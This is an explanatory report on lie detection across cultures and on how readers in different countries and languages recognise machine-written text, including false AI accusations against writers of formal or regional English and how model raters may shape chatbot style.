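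In this experiment, speaking a second language made the students trust speakers less, but being foreign did not. The students leaned towards believing Australians. They also leaned towards believing Colombians who spoke Spanish, but towards disbelieving Colombians who spoke English. They called 58% of the honest Colombians liars when they spoke English, compared with 33% when they spoke Spanish. On a trustworthiness scale from 6 to 42, Colombians averaged 27.0 in Spanish and 22.5 in English, while Australians averaged 26.7.

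Students who heard nothing showed the same bias, so hearing an unfamiliar language can't be its only cause. Bond and Atoum had suggested that such a language reminds listeners how little they know about the speaker's culture, and so encourages them to give the benefit of the doubt. In an earlier analysis of the recordings, the Colombians took longer to answer and gestured less with their hands and arms when they spoke English. Castillo and colleagues think the students may have mistaken the effort of speaking a foreign language for the effort of lying, although their experiment couldn't test this directly.

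In a Hong Kong experiment where speakers and judges came from the same culture, Cheng and Broadhurst (2005) interviewed students about capital punishment in either Cantonese, their first language, or English. The other students who judged them correctly identified more liars when the speakers used English and more truth-tellers when they used Cantonese. We would expect this pattern if judges distrust people speaking a second language, whether or not those people are lying.

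Unfamiliar manners, like speaking a second language, can make a person seem more suspicious. In Dutch experiments by Vrij and Winkel, which Castillo and colleagues summarise, Surinamese participants spoke more slowly, made more speech errors and averted their gaze more than Dutch participants, whether or not they were lying. Vrij and Winkel then filmed Dutch and Surinamese actors giving a statement with the gestures and smiles typical of one group or the other. White Dutch police officers found the Surinamese manner more suspicious, even when a Dutch actor used it.

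Bond proposes that people look for a reason when someone behaves unexpectedly, and settle on lying if they can't think of a better one. In a 1992 experiment by Bond and colleagues, people who tilted their heads oddly or stared seemed dishonest whether or not they were telling the truth. Levine and colleagues (2000) found that such behaviour lowered credibility even when observers had reason to expect it. If that also applies to foreign customs, telling investigators what to expect from a culture may not remove their suspicion. Still, the judges in Bond and Atoum's research did not see people from other cultures as more deceptive than the judges' own compatriots.

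### Why people everywhere expect liars to look away

In *A World of Lies* (2006), the Global Deception Research Team asked 20 men and 20 women in each of 58 countries how they can tell when people are lying. Nearly 64% answered that liars avoid eye contact, which was the most common answer in 51 of the countries. The next most common answers were that liars are nervous (28%), that what they say is incoherent (25%) and that their body movements give them away (25%). Across the 19 most common answers, the frequencies in a typical country correlated .80 with those in the rest of the world.

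In one survey, only 20% of respondents in the United Arab Emirates mentioned eye contact as a sign of lying, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But when respondents in 63 countries were asked directly about eye contact in a second survey, 65% of those in the Emirates said that liars make less of it than usual, compared with 71.5% worldwide. Most respondents in both surveys were students, so the results may exaggerate how alike whole populations are.

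The widespread belief that liars look away is probably mistaken. Experiments, mainly in Western countries, show that people look away almost as often when telling the truth. The Global Deception Research Team suggests that the belief spreads because it discourages lying. Parents can't watch their children all the time, so they teach them that lying is shameful and easy to detect. People in many cultures associate looking away with shame, which would explain why they expect liars to do it.

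Experience does little to correct the belief that liars avoid eye contact. Honest people who sense that someone suspects them become uncomfortable, and their discomfort seems to confirm the suspicion. Observers also tend to underestimate how much eye contact liars made. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is speculative, but it shows how a belief could become almost universal without being accurate.

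Another common belief may be the opposite of the truth. In the second survey, 62% of respondents said that liars tell longer stories than usual, but research on wording has mostly found that lies contain less detail. Long stories aren't always detailed, but someone who acted on this belief could easily distrust the more informative speaker.

### Telling Arabic speakers to rely on detail

If people's beliefs about liars are unreliable, giving them a better cue might help. In some experiments, mostly Western, observers detected lies better when told to judge how detailed an account was. Dando, Sandham and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* with 217 people whose first language was Arabic. Each watched an interview in Arabic with one of two men who had witnessed an argument in which a laptop was badly damaged. One man answered truthfully and gave 41 details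 of the event. The other withheld information for the chance of an extra payment and gave 17.

About half the observers were told to rate the account's detail from 1 to 10 before deciding whether the man was lying, and to treat a rating of 5 or less as a sign of lying. The others made the decision without rating detail. Across both groups, 79% of those who watched the honest man believed him, and 47% of those who watched the liar judged that he was lying. These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.73, which is fairly good, and a response bias (c) of 0.44, which is a clear bias toward believing the speaker. But the study used only one liar and one honest speaker, so the result may reflect these two men more than Arabic speakers in general.

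Dando and colleagues report that observers correctly identified the liar 23% of the time with the instruction and 43% without it. They say that 26 observers with the instruction and 48 without it did so, 74 in total. But they also report that only 51 observers identified him correctly, and that 74 was the total number of "lie" verdicts on both men. The 23% therefore appears to be the share of instructed observers who answered "lie", whichever man they watched. If so, the instruction made observers more trusting, but the figure doesn't show that they became less accurate.

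The cut-off probably explains the extra trust. Observers gave the honest man an average of 7.1 for detail and the liar 6.0, so they noticed the difference, but both averages were above the cut-off of 5. If the ratings followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, about 40% of the liar's observers and 14% of the honest man's would answer "lie" under the rule, or about 27% overall, close to the reported 23%. Treating a rating of 6 or less as a sign of lying would catch about 62% of liars like this one and wrongly accuse about 35% of honest speakers like the other man.

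So the cue seems to have worked among these Arabic speakers, but the cut-off worked badly. The experiment can't show whether culture was responsible, because no Western observers used the same rule on comparable interviews. Dando and colleagues suggest that Arabic speakers may not find a lack of detail suspicious, because they are used to indirect answers and repetition that adds little new information.

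Observers may also have misinterpreted speakers' corrections to their own answers. Among the 156 observers who relied on the men's words at least as much as on their behaviour, 60% said that these corrections had influenced them, more than mentioned any other verbal cue. Dando and colleagues suspect that Arabic speakers see corrections as a warning sign. George, however, lists fewer spontaneous corrections among the signs of lying, so distrusting speakers who correct themselves could mean distrusting honest ones. The observers weren't asked whether they had taken corrections as a sign of lying or of honesty.

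### What transfers

People in very different countries share beliefs about how liars behave, but those beliefs don't make them much more accurate at detecting lies. In Bond's first experiment, accuracy fell from 56% with speakers from the judges' own culture to 49% with foreign speakers. For judges with no leaning towards either answer, that would mean a fall in d′, a measure of sensitivity, from about 0.3 to zero. In later experiments, judges often did as well with foreign speakers as those speakers' compatriots did, particularly when they could hear them. The premise that detection skill transfers only in part therefore has weak support for lies.

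Response bias can change much more, as it did when the Colombians spoke English. It is uncertain how far this applies to written messages, because most of these judges could see or hear the speaker. A transcript would not include the pauses and gestures that seem to have made the Colombians look dishonest.

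## How well readers of different languages recognise machine-written text

Researchers have tested whether readers in different countries can recognise machine-written texts such as news articles, dating profiles and encyclopedia entries. The readers see only the finished text and can't question the writer. Their accuracy ranges from no better than guessing in some studies to almost perfect in others.

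### Rules of thumb that readers share

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, investigated why readers fail to recognise machine-written text. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions for dating, holiday-let host and job-seeker profiles were written by real users or by language models trained to produce such profiles. In the three main experiments, readers were right 50 to 52% of the time. Neither offering them money for correct answers nor telling them immediately whether each answer was right raised their accuracy much above chance.

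Readers still agreed with each other slightly more often than chance, which suggests that they shared some rules of thumb. To find and check these rules, Jakesch and colleagues compared the cues readers relied on with the cues that actually distinguished machine-written text, as Hartwig and Bond had done for lies.

Some of the readers' rules were sound. Readers were 10.5% more likely to judge a profile machine-written if it contained nonsense, and such profiles were 23% more likely to be machine-written. Repetition was also a valid cue, but readers used it too little. Other rules were wrong. Readers were 5% more likely to attribute a profile to a machine if it had grammatical errors, although such profiles were 15% less likely to come from one. They also took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, but both were more common in profiles written by people. They took talk of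 family and the use of "I" as signs of a human writer, but the models used both about as much as people did.

A simple rule that used only nonsense and repetition as cues classified 58.8% of the profiles correctly. The valid cues were therefore weak, as they are for lies, and readers lost even this small advantage by relying on bad cues. This reliance also makes readers easy to fool. When the researchers selected machine-written profiles that fitted readers' rules of thumb, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

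No demographic group in these experiments did better than the others. But the experiments didn't compare cultures, so they can't show whether readers elsewhere would also find talk of family especially human.

### Readers in the United States, Germany and China

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of people in three countries. Its analysis included 2,609 people, each randomly assigned to judge audio, images or text, so only about a third judged text. Those readers saw 30 short news items in their country's language. Half came from a national news organisation, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the other half from real headlines and summaries. Readers rated each item from −3 (definitely not human) to +3 (definitely human).

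Average accuracy was 51.5% in the United States, 54.5% in Germany and 52.5% in China. The shares of texts that readers rated as human make it possible to estimate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) separately:

| Readers | Human texts rated human | Machine texts rated human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.7% | 70.3% | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Germany | 67.5% | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
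| China | 67.9% | 62.8% | 0.14 | 0.39 |

A text that the reader did not rate as human counts as a hit if a machine wrote it and as a false alarm if a person wrote it. For Germany, the hit rate is 40.7% and the false-alarm rate is 32.5%, so d′ = z(.407) − z(.325) = −0.23 + 0.45 = 0.22. These values are rough because the calculation treats a rating of 0 ("unsure") as "not human" and pools readers who may have differed in how readily they rated texts as human.

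All three groups had very low sensitivity, slightly below the average d′ of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for lies. All three also tended to answer "human", the Americans most strongly. General trust in other people doesn't explain that difference in any simple way, since the Chinese participants scored highest on a questionnaire measuring it.

The Germans' small advantage might come from the quality of the texts rather than the skill of the readers. Frank and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 wrote worse German because it had less German text to learn from. Their experiment can't test this explanation, because nobody judged texts in another country's language.

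### Experts in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found much higher accuracy. Nineteen readers judged texts from 16 datasets in nine languages and were right 87.6% of the time on average. To find out how well people can do at best, Wang and colleagues recruited students and researchers who worked with language models. All of them judged texts in their native language except one, who was a proficient speaker of Kazakh. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from about 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

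| Language | Texts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Online answers, student essays, government reports | 97–100% |
| English | Summaries of reviews of scientific papers | 99.8% |
| Russian | News | 100% |
| Russian | Academic summaries | 80% |
| Italian | News | 88–100% |
| Arabic | News | 93–100% |
| Arabic | Article summaries | 82% |
| Arabic | Tweets in dialect | 50% |
| Japanese | News | 86% |
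| Hindi | News | 85% |
| Vietnamese | News summaries | 80% |
| Vietnamese | Wikipedia introductions | 51% |
| Kazakh | Wikipedia passages | 80% |

These figures can't be used to rank languages by difficulty. Accuracy within Arabic alone ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the kind of text, and the English texts were all of one unusual kind. Most datasets also had only one reader, so a low score may reflect that person. The Japanese figure is also doubtful because Wang and colleagues give 86.4% in their main results but 62% in a more detailed account of the test.

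How well readers recognise machine-written text seems to depend a great deal on the kind of text. Wang and colleagues think machine-written Wikipedia entries are hard to recognise because the models learned from so much of Wikipedia. The Vietnamese reader was right about only 50.7% of the introductions, although a few had visible slips. GPT-4o's introduction to the port city of Hai Phong, for instance, praised its appeal to investors, which sounds more like promotion than an encyclopedia. Wang and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Chein and colleagues, in which readers of English correctly identified the authorship of 78% of social media comments but only 57% of news items.

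The way the experiment presented the texts also helped these readers. Most of them saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one. If Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion (the reverse of z), the usual formulas are:

proportion correct with single texts = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

proportion correct with pairs = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

The formula for single texts applies to a reader who favours neither answer. With a pair, the reader can compare the evidence from both texts. The difference averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 because both texts contribute variation. By these formulas, a reader who judges 87.6% of pairs correctly has a d′ of about 1.6 and would judge about 79% of single texts correctly.

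Showing texts in pairs also removes the effect of a bias towards answering "human", because the reader has to call one of the two texts machine-written. Outside an experiment, readers usually see one text at a time, and nobody tells them that half of what they read comes from a machine. Even so, a d′ of 1.6 is far higher than the values for Frank's readers or for people judging lies.

### Missing cultural nuance as a cue

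Wang and colleagues list five general signs of machine-written text, one of which is a lack of regional, cultural and religious nuance. Hindi journalists used idioms, culturally significant phrases and Urdu vocabulary that the machine versions lacked. Human-written Kazakh passages referred to Kazakh culture more often than machine-written ones. People who summarised Arabic articles used religious language accurately, while GPT-4o kept to standard wording.

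Some of the giveaways were errors of register. Japanese news articles normally use a plain style, but the models often wrote them in a polite one. Machine-written Chinese school essays rarely expressed the sadness, anger or confusion of real teenagers, and moved from "first" to "then" to "finally" like an official document. Readers have to know how people in that country normally write to notice such things, so this part of their skill might not transfer.

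Other signs require no cultural knowledge. The models put headlines between asterisks, used bullet points and labelled their verdicts on scientific papers "Decision: Accepted". The Italian reader felt confident after two or three examples because the formatting was so consistent. In one set of Egyptian news articles, the main clue was that GPT-4o divided its articles into short sections, while each human article was a single block of text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the human texts lost some of their formatting when the researchers collected and converted them. In nearly every language, machine texts also contained fewer names, dates and figures.

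A user could remove many of these signs by telling the model to avoid them. In a second round of the experiment, the readers wrote instructions to do this and then judged the resulting texts. Their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. For one collection of Arabic news, the instructions asked for a single paragraph, uneven spacing, precise figures and no formatting marks, and accuracy fell from 100% to 66%.

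Cultural nuance and natural variety in length, structure and emotion were among the hardest things to add this way. The new Kazakh passages contained more dates and names, but they mentioned Kazakh culture only when the topic was explicitly Kazakhstan. When asked about Stephen King's novel *It*, the model misidentified the Kazakh title, attributed the book to a prominent Kazakh author and invented details of the plot.

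This suggests that cultural cues may outlast formatting cues, at least with models from 2024. But the evidence is mostly the readers' own explanations, and people are often wrong about which cues they use. Nobody measured how accurate readers were when a missing cultural reference was the only clue. In the second round, the readers also had the unusual advantage of knowing the new instructions and having studied the earlier texts. After 50 to 70 texts, the Russian readers noticed new patterns, such as academic summaries that kept citing "Smith" and "Jones".

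### One reader and four Arabic dialects

One reader judged all 900 Arabic tweets, one at a time, in four dialects. People had written a third of them, and GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2 had each written another third. The d′ and c values below combine the two models:

| Dialect | Human tweets called human | GPT-4o tweets called machine | Qwen2 tweets called machine | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
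| Egyptian | 52.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Moroccan | 54.0% | 53.3% | 48.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Levantine | 69.3% | 14.7% | 58.7% | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Gulf | 81.3% | 26.7% | 30.7% | 0.33 | 0.73 |

The reader correctly recognised 81% of the human tweets in Gulf Arabic but only 52% of those in Egyptian Arabic. This gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill, because the reader also accepted most of the machine-written Gulf tweets as human. Sensitivity (d′) was low in every dialect, and the differences between dialects are too small to trust with only 75 human tweets in each. The reader's tendency to answer "human" did clearly vary. In Levantine Arabic, the reader accepted 85% of GPT-4o's tweets as human, a higher share than of the real ones.

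Wang and colleagues don't state which dialect the reader grew up speaking, so the table can't show whether familiarity with a dialect makes people more or less trusting. The table also covers only one reader, so it is an illustration rather than evidence about Arabic speakers.

### Local readers and false news about South Africa

If missing or mistaken cultural detail helps readers recognise machine-written text, local readers should have an advantage. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) compared 56 South Africans with 33 people from countries including Germany, Bulgaria, Zimbabwe and Brazil. Everyone read ten real English-language articles about South Africa and ten false versions that GPT-4o made from them. They rated each article from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

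According to Schlippe and colleagues, the South Africans judged the true articles better than the outsiders did and the fake ones worse. On average, their ratings of true news were 1.59 points away from the ideal rating of 5, compared with 2.08 for the outsiders. For fake news, they were 2.49 points away from the ideal rating of 1, compared with 2.19. Converting these distances back into average ratings makes the pattern clearer:

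| Readers | True articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Others | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups rated the fake articles slightly more believable than the true ones, and neither showed any sign of being able to tell them apart. The South Africans gave higher ratings to everything, which made them more accurate on true news and less accurate on fake news. Schlippe and colleagues also attribute this contrast to greater trust.

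South Africans more often explained their ratings by citing their own knowledge of the topic, while outsiders more often cited writing quality and logical coherence. Personal knowledge made up 15.5% of the reasons South Africans gave both when they were right and when they were wrong, so it didn't noticeably help them. Outsiders cited writing quality slightly more often when they were wrong (26.9%) than when they were right (22.1%). Logical coherence was a more promising cue, at 20.0% when they were right and 11.7% when they were wrong.

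Local knowledge may have helped so little because readers can use it to spot a false claim only if they know a fact that contradicts the claim. One true article reported that a provincial police commissioner had accused senior officials of links to organised crime. The false version added that unnamed insiders suspected the commissioner of a personal vendetta. Most South Africans could not have known whether that was true.

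The experiment also mixes recognising machine-written text with judging whether news is true. A reader could have rejected a fake article either by recognising GPT-4o's style or by knowing the facts about South Africa. Readers had to judge only whether the news was fake, and some checked other news sources before answering. The experiment therefore can't show whether local readers are better at recognising machine-written text.

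### Training and experience with chatbots

Training people to recognise machine-written text has had mixed results. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021), an early study of readers of English, tested written advice, annotated examples and pairs of texts to compare. Only the annotated examples helped significantly, and average accuracy reached just 55%.

Feedback worked better for Czech readers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of short passages that continued the same text, one written by the text's human author and the other by GPT-4o. Readers told after each pair whether they had been right averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those told only at the end.

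The feedback seems to have corrected mistaken beliefs. Readers tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times higher when this assumption was true than when it was false, compared with about three times higher with feedback. Readers without feedback were also wrong most often when they felt most certain, which is worrying for anyone who might accuse a student of using AI.

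Feedback had made almost no difference in Jakesch's experiments, possibly because it can help only if the texts contain cues worth learning, and those experiments used models trained to imitate the profiles. The Czech readers could also compare two texts on the same subject. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged ten kinds of text and were right about 59% of the time. They improved by only 0.1 to 0.2% with practice.

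In Milička and colleagues' study, Czech readers without feedback had a d′ of only about 0.2. The team had expected Czech readers to do well, because models have less Czech than English or German to learn from. Frank's German readers had a similar d′, but the comparison is loose because Frank's study used GPT-3 and Milička's used GPT-4o, which writes much better.

Experience with chatbots may help more than a short training session. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired people to judge articles from American newspapers and magazines alongside machine-written articles with the same titles. Four people who didn't use chatbots for writing could hardly tell the articles apart. Five people who often did so identified 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged only 3% of the human ones.

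| Readers | Texts shown | Correct | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milička and colleagues: no feedback | Pairs | 55.4% | 0.2 |
| Milička and colleagues: feedback | Pairs | 65.1% | 0.5 |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | Single texts | 59% | 0.5 |
| Russell and colleagues: little experience of writing with chatbots | Single texts | 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues: experts | Single texts | 95% | 3.3 |

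The experts knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised their frequent use of lists of three. One noticed that the models often named invented people Emily or Sarah. The less experienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and so mistook many human-written texts for machine-written ones.

However, the experts were not typical chatbot users. Russell and colleagues found one of them in a first group of five readers, then tested ten more people who edited professionally and used chatbots often. Only four of those ten passed both stages of the test. The 95% figure also slightly overstates the experts' accuracy, because they were chosen for doing well on those same articles. But they still did well in later rounds, and a majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

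The Czech study found no significant link between accuracy and how often people used AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues, because the Czech questionnaire asked only about frequency, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day learns less about its prose than someone who edits that prose for a living. One of Russell's four unsuccessful readers used chatbots daily, but not for writing. Together, the studies suggest that close attention to machine text helps readers recognise it more than exposure alone does, although Russell's sample is too small to settle the question.

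### Readers and texts from different cultures

A proper test of transfer would have readers from two cultures judge the same set of human and machine texts, drawn from both cultures. Frank and colleagues used different texts in each country, and Wang and colleagues used different readers for each language. Schlippe and colleagues had two groups read the same articles, but the articles were about only one country. None of these experiments had the same people judge texts from their own culture and from another.

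Russell and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because all their articles came from American publications but only one of their five experts spoke American English. Three spoke South African English and one spoke British English. Over all five rounds, the American English speaker identified 97% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 6% of the human-written ones. The South African English speakers identified between 88% and 97% and wrongly flagged between 1% and 12%, so judging articles from another country evidently didn't prevent them from doing very well.

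The British expert caught only 59%, but informal language seems to explain the misses better than nationality does. This reader did well until the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro model, which used more contractions and informal expressions. The reader took these as signs of a human author and caught 17% of the machine-written articles, down from 93% in the previous round. When the researchers then told the model to sound more human, the reader caught none.

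Wang and colleagues summarise a study by Guo and colleagues in which eight frequent users of language models and nine people with little or no experience of them judged answers by an earlier ChatGPT model. The experienced readers correctly judged 93% of texts in Chinese, their native language, and 90% of texts in English. The inexperienced readers correctly judged 54% and 48%. If the same people judged both sets, as seems likely from the matching group sizes, reading in a foreign language lowered accuracy by a few percentage points, while inexperience lowered it by about 40.

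These comparisons suggest that familiarity with a model's habits transfers fairly well, at least between varieties of English. They don't show whether that familiarity still helps when the best clue is something only a local would notice, such as the missing Urdu words in a Hindi news report.

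## Formal English and false accusations of using AI

Readers who judge authorship by unreliable cues will sometimes falsely accuse people of using AI. People whose usual English resembles a chatbot's are especially likely to be accused, but groups of readers differ on what sounds like a chatbot. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons two groups gave for thinking that a text came from AI. It used 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors had placed on suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026, about half of them with a stated reason, and a survey of 74 high-school and university students in Vermont.

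### Wording that doesn't fit its setting

Students mostly associated AI with neutral writing that lacked emotion or opinions, while Wikipedia editors suspected AI when a text was enthusiastic, opinionated or promotional. Some students took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, and others took the absence of errors as one. Even so, over 90% of students felt they could at least sometimes recognise AI writing.

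Morgenstern and colleagues explain the contrast with the linguistic concept of pragmatic infelicity, wording that is correct but doesn't fit its setting. Friends expect some feeling in each other's messages, so a balanced answer seems wrong, while an encyclopedia's readers expect balance and find enthusiasm out of place. Students often described AI text as "overly" formal or "too" detailed, and one thought the dashes didn't belong in an informal conversation. On this view, whether a text "sounds like AI" depends partly on a community's expectations, so the same paragraph could sound artificial in one community and ordinary in another.

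The comparison is loose because students described AI writing in general, while editors explained their decisions about particular pages. Both groups could also be right, since a chatbot may avoid taking sides on a moral question and still write about a town in the style of a tourist brochure. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the reasons given partly reflect a few people's habits. Most importantly, Morgenstern and colleagues didn't check whether AI had written the tagged pages, so their evidence shows which cues people say they use, but not how valid those cues are or how many accusations were false.

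The editors' reasons also became less specific. In December 2025, roughly 80% of reasons were based on a feature of the text. By September 2026, fewer than 20% were, and more than 80% relied on an outside authority, such as a list of AI signs or a noticeboard where volunteers coordinate clean-up work. This makes an accusation harder to answer, because a writer can defend a particular word or sentence but has little to respond to when the only reason is a link to a noticeboard.

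Some accusations of using AI may be attempts to dismiss a reply or end a discussion, regardless of who wrote the reply. Several of the students interpreted one exchange this way. In it, one person says that ghosting is never acceptable, another replies that some situations are more complicated, and the first answers that "this feels very chatgpt".

### "Delve" and the English of exams

In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that an unsolicited email used the word "delve", which he took as a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians replied that the word is ordinary in their English. The dispute drew attention to a wider problem, which is that readers can mistake formal English for AI writing. English speakers in several former British colonies learn a more formal style than many American readers expect.

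In an essay, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang describes working on a proposal for days, then being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. Olang concedes that his writing resembles ChatGPT's, since both often use balanced sentences, linking phrases and dashes.

Olang traces these habits to the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, an exam that helped decide which secondary school a child could attend. Pupils had forty minutes to write an English composition, and their teachers spent years preparing them for it. They learned to open with a proverb, to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked", and to end with a moral. He sees this style as a legacy of the formal English of colonial administrators and missionaries, which remained a mark of education after independence.

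One writer's account can't show how often Kenyans face such accusations, or how closely their English resembles a chatbot's. But it does suggest how a cue could work well for a reader's usual writers and badly for others. Suppose a reader uses formality to distinguish American writers from chatbots. On an invented scale, Americans average 0, Kenyans 1 and chatbots 1.5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the reader attributes every text above 0.75 to a machine, the results would be:

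| Human writers | Machine texts called machine | Human texts called machine | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 77% | 23% | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Kenyans | 77% | 60% | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Raising the cut-off to 1.25 for the Kenyans would remove the bias, but the reader would still accuse 40% of them and miss 40% of the machine texts. Even a reader who learned what is normal in Kenya would need another cue, because formality separates Kenyans from chatbots less well than it separates Americans from chatbots.

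### Accusations against prizewinning stories

In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*, the American professor Ethan Mollick wrote on Bluesky that the story looked "100% AI generated". Other readers pointed to its dashes, about 28 in 3,385 words, and its many statements of the form "not this, but that". *Granta* asked the chatbot Claude about the story, and it answered that a human had almost certainly not written it unaided. Scroll.in reported that the detection program Pangram also flagged the story, along with winning stories by writers from Malta and India.

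Nazir insisted the story was his own work. He argued that detectors wrongly flag polished prose as AI-generated, and said he dictates his writing because chronic health conditions keep him from typing for long. Coming from the same region didn't lead other writers to defend him. Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian writer who had won the regional prize in 2015, thought the story drifted between ideas as AI stories do.

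The critic Lina Abushouk, whom Global Voices quotes, argues that publishers and judges have rewarded a formula for "authentic" postcolonial fiction, with heavy atmosphere and images of poverty and endurance, and that a language model can easily reproduce it. If she is right, a person who follows the formula could sound like a model too, so her explanation could apply whether or not Nazir used AI. This source of confusion would differ from Olang's exam English because it is a literary fashion rather than a variety of English.

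The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It used no AI tools for this review, partly because of concerns about writers' consent. In June its director-general announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories (Farook, 2026). Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, although *Granta* had ended its partnership with the competition. The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* reports that the Foundation also postponed the opening of the 2027 competition to strengthen its safeguards.

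A similar dispute followed in October, when *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. The organisers interviewed Kundizeza, analysed his drafts and upheld the award (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). They found he had worked on the story for 27 hours, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Ellah Wakatama, the prize's chair, told NPR that such accusations reflect racism.

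Drafts and timestamps are better evidence of authorship than a story's style, because they show how the text developed. However, both organisations were investigating winners they had chosen themselves, and only they have seen the evidence, so readers can't check their suspicions against it. The official findings favour both writers but don't explain why readers suspected the stories or why software flagged them.

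A general confusion between regional English and AI text doesn't explain the results well. *The Atlantic* told NPR that Pangram had rated the stories of all 25 previous Caine winners as entirely human. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, reports that the program assessed every winning Commonwealth story since 2012 and flagged only three writers. If Pangram generally mistook African or Caribbean literary English for AI text, it should have flagged many more, though it could still have misjudged an individual writer's style. Detectors also vary widely. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, found that the false-positive rates of 13 other programs ranged from 0% to 100% on academic texts by non-native English speakers.

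### How a model could pick up its raters' style

Olang thinks that chatbots resemble Kenyan writers because both learned from formal English, the chatbots from books, academic papers and legal documents. Another possible cause is the people who rate a model's answers during post-training:

1. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, can write in many styles.
2. AI companies pay people to write example answers and to choose the better of two answers from the model. Many of these raters live in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines.
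3. If the raters slightly prefer the formal English that their schools rewarded, training makes the model use it more.
4. Readers elsewhere, who encounter this style mainly in chatbots' answers, learn to treat it as a sign of AI.
5. They then suspect people who learned the same style at school.

Even a slight preference could have a noticeable effect. Suppose two answers differ only in that one contains "delve", and raters choose that answer 55% of the time. A common training method turns this preference into a difference in score:

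r = ln(.55 ÷ .45) = 0.20

Training then multiplies the odds of the model giving the preferred answer over the other by e^(r ÷ β), where β is a setting that limits how far training can change the model. If r is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about seven. A preference that the raters might not notice could therefore become an obvious habit in the model.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters prefer words that chatbots overuse. They recruited English speakers from the Global South, the mostly poorer regions where companies often hire raters, and asked them to choose between texts. The participants preferred texts containing the overused words, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. They tended not to prefer texts with "delve" or "nuanced",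 possibly because both words were well known as signs of ChatGPT. The experiment supports the idea that raters influence a model's vocabulary, but it would link that influence to regional English only if raters from other places liked the same words less.

### Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Nigerian English

In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for signs that Nigerian raters had influenced two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The data company Scale AI closed its rating platform to workers in Nigeria between the two releases. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI. If so, Nigerians may have rated Llama 2's answers but probably not Llama 3.1's.

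Chooi gave the same prompts to the base and post-trained versions of both models. The next step was to count the bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words, in their answers and compare the frequencies with those in collections of Nigerian and American English. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for texts with no bigrams in common. For each version of a model, Chooi calculated:

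Δ = distance from US English − distance from Nigerian English

shift = Δ after post-training − Δ before post-training

A positive shift means that post-training moved the model towards Nigerian English relative to American English, but the model may still have moved away from both. For example, if its distance from American English rose from .60 to .66 and its distance from Nigerian English rose from .62 to .64, the shift would be .04.

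The base models had similar values of Δ. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it, by a smaller amount. Llama 2 and the Nigerian texts favoured "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1 and the American texts favoured the contracted forms "it's a" and "it's not".

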